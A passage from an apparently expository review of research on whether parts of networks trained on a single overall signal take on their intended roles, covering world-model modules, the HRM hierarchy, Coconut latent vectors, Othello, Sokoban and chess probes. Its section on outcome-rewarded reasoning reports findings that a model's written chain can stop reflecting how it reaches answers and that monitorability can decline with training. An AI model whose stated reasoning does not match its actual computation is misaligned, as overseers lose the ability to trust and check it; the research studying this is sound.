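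The module had therefore learned the difficult part of the task, the swing, but did not model balance accurately. After the swing, occasional real observations were enough to keep the pole up. When the agents saw real observations more often, they didn't need the module, and it learned little.

The researchers also trained a module of the same size to predict the next observation, a local target. To their surprise, policies that learned inside the reward-trained module sometimes did better than those that learned inside the predictive one. The advantage disappeared when they made the predictive module ten times as wide. This fits the argument that a small model should use its capacity for what matters to decisions.

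In a second task, the agent moved around a grid to collect apples and avoid fires, and saw only a 5 × 5 area. When the agent moves right, a correct prediction should shift everything in view one column to the left, with only the new column uncertain. Freeman and colleagues measured how well the module's output matched the real next view after moves in each direction. A typical convolutional module, which applies the same small calculation at every square, predicted reliably only for moves down and to the right. This was enough for the agent to do well. As with the countdown in the five-square game, training on reward did not correct the module's wrong predictions for other moves.

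A fully connected module, in which every output can depend on every input, had about nine times as many parameters as the convolutional module and could have represented a better predictor. Its outputs bore no interpretable relation to the next view, yet its agents scored only slightly, though consistently, lower than those with convolutional modules. The policy had apparently learned its own way to decode the outputs.

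In the third task, a car race, a separately trained encoder compressed the images. The agents could still drive with 70% of the frames missing. Decoded images from a module trained with 10% of the frames showed the car shifting on the road and upcoming bends. After a long time without a real frame, the decoded images showed a bend that wasn't there. Modules also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view.

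These modules resembled predictors partly because real observations and module outputs entered the policy through the same inputs, so a simple policy could use an output only if it looked roughly like an observation. The researchers usually kept the policy small for this reason. MuZero has no such restriction, since its prediction network can use one code for encoded states and another for unrolled ones. The fully connected module shows that shared inputs can fail to make outputs resemble observations when the policy is large enough to learn a second code.

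These results also depend on how much the agent sees. The module wasn't needed when the agent received too many real observations, and the agent couldn't perform the task when it received too few. The tests inside the module are limited evidence, because they show that an agent can learn a useful skill from it, but not that its individual predictions are correct.

### High-level and low-level reasoning

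*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, HRM, with a "high-level" module named for slow, abstract planning and a "low-level" module named for fast, detailed computation. This design borrows from the brain, where different areas work at different speeds. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples per task, HRM solved very difficult Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles.

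Each module has its own latent state. In every cycle, the low-level state z_L changes several times, and then the high-level state z_H changes once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the encoded puzzle. After a few cycles, an output layer computes a complete answer from z_H. In the later tests, HRM can repeat this process up to 16 times, each time starting from the states it last reached.

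The supervised loss compares the answer with the correct solution after each repetition. A small extra part learns when to stop from a reward for correct answers, but nothing trains f_H to plan or f_L to work out details. The two modules have the same architecture and size, and differ only in their inputs, how often they run and which of them feeds the output.

Wang and colleagues offered some evidence that training makes the modules different. They recorded both states while HRM solved 100 Sudoku puzzles and calculated the participation ratio:

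PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ measures how much the state varies along one of its main directions. PR is 3 if the state varies equally in three directions and not at all in others, and 1 if it varies in only one. In the trained network, PR was about 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level one, while in an untrained network both were close to 41. The researchers compared this with the mouse brain, where higher areas also have more varied activity.

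The modules did come to differ, but the high-level state's greater variety doesn't show that it represents a plan. It might be more varied only because it feeds the output layer and has to encode the whole answer. Wang and colleagues themselves stress that this evidence is correlational.

### Removing the hierarchy

If HRM succeeds because a planner directs a worker, removing that division should make it perform worse. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared the published HRM with networks that lack the division. An ordinary Transformer that refined a single state 16 times solved slightly more of the difficult Sudoku puzzles than HRM. Networks that did not refine their answers got more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong. Refining the answer repeatedly was clearly more important for Sudoku than the hierarchy, which was not important. The researchers trained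 the comparison networks themselves and matched their settings only broadly, so the small difference between HRM and the single-state network means little.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) went further with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. The model keeps both latent states but updates them with the same network (*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, 2026), so this level of performance does not require a separate planner and worker.

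This result doesn't rule out a division of labour between the states. The shared network receives the puzzle only when it updates the low-level state, so it can compute different things in the two updates. The result also doesn't show what HRM's own modules do, since a system can divide its work even if a simpler system does well without doing so.

### Which module holds the solution?

Rodrigues and Kang looked for the division inside HRM by changing its states. For Sudoku, they set the high-level state to zero at one of the 16 repetitions. The share of correct squares fell by 6.8 percentage points when they did this at the first repetition and by 26.0 at the last. Zeroing the low-level state at a single repetition had much weaker effects. Freezing the high-level state after an early repetition lowered the share by 9.1 points, but freezing the low-level state made almost no difference.

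They also replaced the high-level state with one from a different puzzle. The answer shifted towards the other puzzle and overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits. They concluded that the high-level state holds a draft of the solution, which HRM gradually improves. A draft is quite different from an abstract plan, although it is what one would expect in the state that feeds the output.

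The size of these effects is hard to interpret. Zeroing the high-level state at every repetition lowered performance by 19.3 points, less than zeroing it only at the last repetition did. Zeroing the low-level state at every repetition lowered performance by about as much. An all-zero state is also unlike any state that occurred in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

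In mazes, the modules had different roles. HRM found most of the route in the first repetition. Setting the high-level state to zero throughout reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, while doing the same to the low-level state reduced it by 8.5, which makes the high-level state look more important. But replacing a state with one from another maze gave nearly the opposite result. Replacing the low-level state reduced the share by 43 to 56 points from the fifth repetition on. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last repetition, when it reduced the share by 26 points.

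Rodrigues and Kang concluded that when HRM solves a maze, the low-level state holds the route while the model works on it, and the high-level state matters most for the final output. The Sudoku and maze versions of HRM have the same architecture and module names but were trained separately, so a module's function depended on the task as well as its place in the network.

Probes would not have revealed this difference, because the information they looked for was easy to read from either state. In the maze network, a probe for whether the current answer contained a valid path was 95.7% accurate on the high-level state and 92.1% accurate on the low-level one. In the Sudoku network, probes for broken rules were about 88% accurate on both states. Yet HRM did not seem to depend on the directions the probes used, since removing them did no more damage than removing random ones.

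It is also unclear how HRM as a whole solves problems. Wang and colleagues decoded its intermediate answers and thought that its work on Sudoku resembled a search that backtracks from dead ends. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM has several fixed points, states that further updates leave unchanged, and that some of them correspond to wrong answers. HRM "guesses" by settling at the first one it reaches. Ren and Liu studied the whole system, so their result doesn't show what each module contributes. But it weakens the case for a planner that directs a search, because a network that settles on the first answer it reaches may not need a planner or a search.

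## Reasoning steps trained only on the final answer

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a question. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute each token from all the tokens before it, so the chain sits between question and answer much as a latent state sits between an encoder and a planner. The chain is an unusual component because it has no parameters of its own, and the same network writes and reads it. But it has a stated function, which is to work out the answer.

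Developers now commonly train these models with reinforcement learning on whether the answer is correct. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines an outcome-based reward as one that depends on the text only through its final token. Under the policy-gradient rule from earlier, this one reward scales the update for every token in the chain and the answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a question asks how many pencils remain when someone has 12 boxes of 8 and gives away 20. A model that writes "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 20 = 76" gets a reward of 1. So does a model that writes "12 × 8 = 86, 86 − 20 = 76", and training then makes both of its mistakes more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on a reward of this kind. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues point out in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) that it treats an incorrect chain exactly like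 a correct one if the answer is right.

Over many attempts, the reward favours chains that lead to correct answers more often, but a chain can do this without being true or even relevant. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as an English speaker would understand them. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one cycle to the next, and this role need not match their English meaning.

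Two things can still make the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer. First, before the reward training, the model learned to predict a huge amount of human text, in which "12 × 8 =" usually comes before "96" and conclusions usually follow from the steps above them. Reward training starts from these patterns. Second, some problems need more steps in sequence than a network can carry out in one pass through its layers. If the network writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, it can continue the calculation from there. If it left out the intermediate results on such a problem, it would give wrong answers and get less reward. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies a task of this type, in which arrows form two separate chains and the model has to name the end of the chain that contains a given point. It concludes that rewarding the answer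 does lead to reasoning, but only with the right training data.

### Solution traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the steps need to relate to the problem at all. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The networks started from random weights, so human text had no influence on them. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a search for a path, and the path.

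The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and next explores the one with the lowest value of:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance from the cell to the goal. The trace records every cell that A* adds to the list or explores, with its g and h. A trace therefore has one exact meaning, unlike a paragraph of English, and a program can check it by replaying the search. The researchers' checker rejects a trace if, for example, it enters a wall, explores a cell that is not on the list, or leads to a path that differs from the network's answer.

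They then made a second version of the training data by shuffling the traces among the mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the search trace from another maze. They did this for two sets of 500,000 problems, one of mazes without loops and one of grids with randomly scattered walls, and tested the networks on several kinds of new problems.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Paths found, same kind of maze | Paths found, caves dug by a random walk |
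| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for any path they found. Yet they did better than the networks trained on correct traces on nearly every kind of maze, and far better than a network trained on paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and got largely similar results.

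It isn't clear how an irrelevant trace helps. It might teach the network general facts about grids, or the extra tokens might let the network do more internal computation to find the path. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, because accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces and recovered as that share approached 100%.

Results are more mixed for the networks trained on correct traces. In loopless mazes, 97.7% of correct answers came with a valid trace, even though a single illegal operation invalidates a trace of a thousand tokens or more. In mazes with scattered walls, 81.1% did. Valmeekam and colleagues apply a strict standard, treating anything below 100% as evidence against a reliable link. Their better evidence comes from harder mazes. One network learned from traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and on new problems in that range,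 87.9% of its correct answers had valid traces. On problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found only 16.2% of the paths, and 51.8% of those had valid traces.

The experiments show that a network can give accurate answers without meaningful steps. Because all these networks learned their traces by imitation, the experiments don't show that rewarding answers makes meaningful steps lose their meaning.

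### What rewarding the answer does to the steps

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the same networks with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem. This improved the answers every time but never made the traces noticeably more valid. The network trained on correct traces of loopless mazes went from 79.9% to 89.6% correct answers, and its traces stayed about as valid as before. The network trained on correct traces of scattered walls went from 56.2% to 89.1%, but its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The network trained on swapped traces of loopless mazes reached 99.5% and still produced no valid traces.

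Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the effect in pretrained language models. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 tasks such as geometry problems and operations on matrices. They used two scores. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain short and forces the model to answer early:

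CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the length of the chain, and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer when it has only the first k tokens of the chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. CIR is 0 if the model gives its final answer the same probability before the first step as after the last. The second score, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses another model, which receives the chain with the answer deleted. SR is the share of cases in which this second model gives the same answer with and without the question.

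After training, CIR had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Eighteen tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1, which means the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote the chain. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, for example, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them. On matrix operations, it became more accurate while its chains shrank to vague plans.

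Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need the chain on tasks like these, and tested this by training a version that answered immediately. Where both scores had ended below 0.15, answering immediately worked about as well as using a chain. Where either score had ended higher, the version with a chain was better by an average of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the view that a chain keeps its function when the task requires one. Otherwise, the reward has little influence on what the chain contains.

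Tasks with high scores before training also tended to have high scores afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. For eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, the researchers first had the model imitate chains from a stronger model. With 64 of these examples, CIR rose to about 0.4 during reward training instead of falling to about 0.05.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports more optimistic findings. Training on verifiable answers can make reasoning more monitorable, meaning more useful to an observer who wants to know what a model is doing. But the paper also finds that these gains often stop or reverse with extended training, and that allowing longer texts in training may reduce them even when performance improves. Reasoning was also less monitorable on harder tasks. This is a little surprising if hard problems force a model to write down its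 intermediate results, although a chain of reasoning could contain every necessary result and still be hard to follow.

### Coconut's vectors

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model's reasoning steps are vectors instead of words. Normally, a language model converts its last latent state into a token and reads that token as its next input. Coconut feeds the latent state straight back in, usually about six times, before the model writes its answer.

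Coconut starts from a pretrained model (GPT-2, in these experiments) and ordinary written solutions, and removes the writing in stages:

| Stage | What follows the question |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | Vector, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | Vector, vector, step 3, answer |
| 3 | Vector, vector, vector, answer |

For arithmetic, two vectors replace each step. The loss covers only the text after the vectors. Hao and colleagues stress that the loss trains the vectors to help predict that text, not to compress the steps they replace. In the early stages, that text includes the remaining written steps, which give the vectors some guidance, but by the last stage it includes only the answer.

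Coconut answered 34.1% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K correctly when its training was guided in stages, but only 14.4% when it was trained on questions and answers alone. A model that answered immediately scored 16.5%, so the signal from the answer alone did not produce useful intermediate steps here.

Hao and colleagues based their main conclusion about the vectors on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug, that every wug is a blicket and that Rex is a dax, among many distracting facts, and ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Coconut solved 97.0% of these puzzles, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its steps. To see what the vectors held, the researchers interrupted the model after one or two of them and made it continue in words. In one puzzle, after the first vector, the model gave its highest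 probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which followed from another candidate, not from "lempus". The researchers interpreted this as a breadth-first search, in which a vector holds several possible next steps at once and the model gradually rules out the wrong ones.

The paper's control experiments cast doubt on how much the vectors helped with the puzzles. A model trained through the same stages with a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector solved 96.6% of them, and one with nothing in place of the removed steps solved 95.5%. The vectors made a clear difference only in arithmetic, where the model that used them got 34.1% of answers correct, compared with 24.1% for the model with pause tokens and 21.6% for the one with nothing.

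### Removing and swapping the vectors

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested directly whether Coconut's answers depend on its vectors. They trained several models, then removed the vectors or pause tokens before the answer. One model used CODI, another latent reasoning method, which trains a model's latent states to match those of a model that writes out its steps.

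| Model | Logic puzzles, intact / removed | Arithmetic, intact / removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| Pause tokens with Coconut's stages | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |

The vectors were unnecessary in the logic puzzles, the task for which Hao and colleagues had proposed the parallel search. The pause-token model showed the same search-like pattern of probabilities, although it feeds no latent state back in and so cannot build up a search from one vector to the next.

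In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) similarly found that removing the vectors from four pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut never lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point. When they decoded the vectors, the final answer dominated from the start, so the models had apparently found it while reading the question and then simply kept it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained models that could each answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning with vectors. On logic puzzles, accuracy with the vectors was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when answering immediately. The original advantage therefore seems to come from training on written solutions, not from the vectors.

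A network without pretraining behaved differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on a simplified version of the puzzles. A two-layer network solved 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them, and the vectors seemed to hold several possible next steps. This fits *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), which analyses how Coconut's training can produce such a search. The training can therefore produce parallel search, but the pretrained models learned an easier solution, which the loss did not penalise.

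In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped the reasoning between exam questions instead of removing it. Swapping written steps lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 62.8% to 43.4%. With Coconut's vectors, accuracy barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, and three other models gave similar results. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiments, because the models had learned to use vectors on logic puzzles and might never have learned to use them for exam questions.

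The strongest evidence that the vectors matter comes from arithmetic. Removing them cut Coconut's accuracy to 7.7%, well below the 16.5% of Hao and colleagues' model trained to answer immediately, so part of the fall probably reflects an unfamiliar input rather than lost reasoning. But Aswal and colleagues also gave the model a different question and inserted all the vectors from the original one. This restored the original output better than any other replacement they tried in arithmetic, but had no such effect in the logic puzzles.

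Even where the vectors matter, they don't match the written steps one to one. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one vector at a time to zero and measured the effect on later ones. Each written step mainly affected the next, but a vector's influence often skipped the vectors right after it, sometimes going straight to the last one. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that a fully trained Coconut model given fewer vectors than usual gives the answer directly instead of writing out the missing steps. The paper suggests that the model gradually loses the match between vectors and steps as training removes the written steps.

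The vectors for arithmetic are still partly readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into its ten most likely tokens and searched these for the numbers in a correct solution. For a question about three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, they found 30, 40 and 70 in the right order. They counted numbers from the question as already available. On this basis, they recovered a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, but for only 24% to 36% of wrong ones. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time.

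They call this evidence correlational, and Aswal and colleagues' control shows why. Intermediate results were easier to decode from the pause-token model than from CODI, yet removing the pause tokens reduced its accuracy far less. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the vectors may be readable only because both Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, so a model that learned to reason in vectors without written solutions might be much harder to decode.

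## When training on an overall signal does produce legible parts

Some networks trained on one overall signal learn internal representations of a game board or a plan that researchers can read and change, although no component had its own training target for this. Researchers disagree about how often to expect this.

### What reward leaves behind

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued about this in the comments on a post by Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of networks. The post was about a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello and seemed to keep track of the board. A second network, trained on expert games, seemed to track it much less well. A reader suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing the layers that had learned the board, and then training new layers on top to play well.

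Branwen expected this to fail if training went on long enough. He argued that fully trained Othello agents would all become value equivalent and ignore whatever did not affect the reward, even if the designers had built a correct model into them. He imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first turn. The best agent would press the button and need to know nothing else about the game. He also mentioned chess endgame databases, which play perfectly but contain neither chess concepts that a person could find nor the model used to compute them.

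Turner doubted that real training gets close to this limit. Developers stop training large language models well before they converge, because continuing would be a poor use of computing power. Many different sets of parameters can also produce the same optimal policy, and some may use a world model while others use shortcuts. Turner thought it was more useful to ask about the inductive biases of training, its tendencies to reach some solutions rather than others.

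The button example shows that an agent can get full reward without a world model, but not that training would remove a model the agent already had. If the numbers that represent the board stop affecting the output, the parameters that compute them get no gradient from the loss. Those parameters then change only through other effects, such as a penalty on large parameters, random drift, or other tasks that need the same capacity. The strength of these effects depends on inductive biases, so Turner has the better argument on this point.

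Branwen conceded much of this for large systems. Outside simple problems like Othello, he expected most agents to stop short of full convergence and keep traces of what they had learned before. For example, he doubted that training a large pretrained language model to control a robot would ever remove most of its knowledge of the world. But he expected a smaller, faster model trained to copy that robot's behaviour to lose much more. This would be a problem for anyone trying to check the smaller model's safety by examining what it knows about the world.

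### Two Othello networks

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained both Othello networks only to predict the next move in a list of moves, with no reward for winning. The second network therefore doesn't show what maximising reward does to a world model, although Branwen thought it did.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of nearby discs, but the networks' only input was the list of squares played so far. One network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other on 80% of a set of about 140,000 championship games.

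| Training data | Games | Illegal predictions | Squares misread by the best probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random legal games | 20 million | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Championship games | about 112,000 | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| None (random weights) | 0 | 93.29% | 25.4% |

The championship network represented the board less accurately, but it was trained on nearly 180 times fewer games and was also much worse at predicting legal moves. The comparison changes both the amount and the kind of data but not the training objective, so it shows almost nothing about the effect of training on reward. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that this objective differs from that of AlphaZero, which is trained to win.

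The experiments are much better evidence that a network can learn a model from prediction alone. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it had not just memorised games. They also changed its internal state until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked equally well for boards that could never occur in a real game. The network therefore used its representation of the board to predict moves.

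Li and colleagues needed a two-layer probe because linear probes misread more than 20% of the squares. This weakened their evidence, since a two-layer probe might compute part of the board layout itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* later found linear representations of the board in the same network, which largely resolves this concern. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

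### What competence at many goals implies

An agent that learns only to win at Othello has a single goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every such goal:

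P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, a researcher can calculate an estimate p̂ with an error of at most:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense without having learned anything about some rare events.

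In the proof, a researcher offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and that the agent can always close the door and try again. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve by pulling the lever ten times and having the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The researcher designs the goal so that the agent's actions reveal which option it is pursuing.

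The best agent picks the more likely option. The door has a 35% chance of opening at most 6 times and a 62% chance of opening at most 7 times, so as the researcher raises r, the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 7. This switch shows that the lever works about 70% of the time. More pulls give a more precise estimate. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices only narrow the probability to a range.

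Richens and colleagues also proved that this fails for agents whose goals concern only the next state. To open the door on the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work, so even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the probabilities.

Competence at every goal is a demanding requirement, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that did not meet it. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals of each length tested. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became competent at longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, a case the earlier work had left open.

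The theorem does not show where in the agent the model is. The procedure's estimates are based only on the actions the agent takes when given goals, not on its internals. A large enough lookup table of actions would produce the same estimates. In an agent with a policy network and a dynamics network, all the information could be in the policy network and none in the dynamics network. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

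### Recovering a model from values

Some agents estimate how much reward each action will bring instead of choosing actions directly. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, showed how to recover a model from these estimates if the agent has learned them for several goals. Their method searches for the transition probabilities P that make the agent's values consistent with each other:

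Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g)

Q is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. M(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of what follows.

Additional goals can correct the mistake in the game with the red and blue rooms. Opening the door always leads to the red room, but each room is worth 1 point on the next move, so with a discount factor of 0.9, M is 0.9 for both. The equation becomes:

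0.9 = 0.9 · P(red) + 0.9 · P(blue)

This is true for any pair of probabilities that add up to 1, including those of the model that always returns the blue room. Now add a second goal that gives a point only in the red room:

0.9 = 0.9 · P(red) + 0 · P(blue)

Only P(red) = 1 satisfies this equation, so an agent with correct values for both goals has enough information to identify the room behind the door.

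In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost all choices of rewards, because they give each state a different M. The two rooms are an exception because their rewards are equal. Such ties are common when an agent gets a reward only at the end of a maze, since all squares at the same distance from the end have the same value. When the environment involves chance, Letcher and colleagues' general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. They also proved that learning the values of more policies, or using other discount factors, cannot in general make up for having only one goal.

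In practice, a few goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a two-jointed robot arm to any of four positions. The agents' values were only roughly correct, but the recovered model predicted the arm's movements very accurately. New policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at tasks the agents had never been trained on, such as turning the joints at a certain speed.

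Letcher and colleagues also trained agents on MountainCar, some with goals about the car's position and others with goals about its velocity. The two models recovered from these agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real environment. They take this as a sign that agents with different aims can learn similar models. However, the shared errors could also come from the network architecture or the recovery method, which were the same for both.

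*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) looks for a world model in an agent that learned Crafter, a survival game, by reinforcement learning. The researchers changed one detail of a situation at a time and recorded how the agent's predicted value changed. They concluded that after long training, the value function had learned that rewards are limited, what each achievement requires, and what raises or lowers health. This shows that the agent has learned what matters for reward, but it is weaker evidence for a world model as defined earlier, because a network could learn an object's value without predicting what happens next.

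### Plans in a network without a planner

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of legible structure inside an agent trained on reward. The agent learned to play Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It had no dynamics network or tree search. Each of its three layers updated its internal state three times before every move.

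The researchers guessed that the agent might represent its plans square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. If the agent would not do so again, the correct answer was "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square, and did far better than a probe given the contents of the same square on the board.

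When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It sometimes started with a direct but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it wait five turns before moving, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate.

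Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that route takes. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

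| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors also diverted the agent fairly often, but the probe vectors worked much better. The agent carried out the specific plan that the researchers had written into it, which is stronger evidence than a drop in performance would be. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

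The probes show what the agent plans to do and where the boxes will go as a result, but not what would happen after moves it doesn't plan to make, so the plans are not a full world model. No single component contains the planner, since probes could read the plans from all three layers. The architecture probably made the plans easier to find, because each layer stores its numbers in an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

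### Look-ahead in a chess network

A year earlier, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had found something similar in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally uses a tree search, but they studied its policy network alone, which picks a move after a single pass. This network learned to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, not directly from reward, so its training targets already contained the results of looking ahead.

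The researchers selected 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They then replaced the network's internal state for one square with its state from a slightly altered position. Doing this at a middle layer for the square where the network's follow-up move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the square of the immediate move and the square that differed between the two positions.

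The researchers also identified a part of the network that often carried information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the immediate one. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this part to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe was 92% accurate at predicting where the follow-up move would land, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

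This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but the researchers did not work out its algorithm. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the interventions had no effect in some puzzles. Removing the direction the probe found often harmed the network's play, but so did other changes of similar size. The researchers also did not show that they could use the probe to make the network choose a different move, as Bush and colleagues later did in Sokoban.

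*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override the look-ahead, so an algorithm found inside a network does not necessarily determine its output.

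### Conditions that favour legible structure

The best-supported condition is training on many goals. Each additional goal can rule out some of the models that a single reward allows, as in the example of the two rooms. The theorem and the robot-arm experiments support this, but they show only that the agent has the information, not that any single component holds it in readable form.

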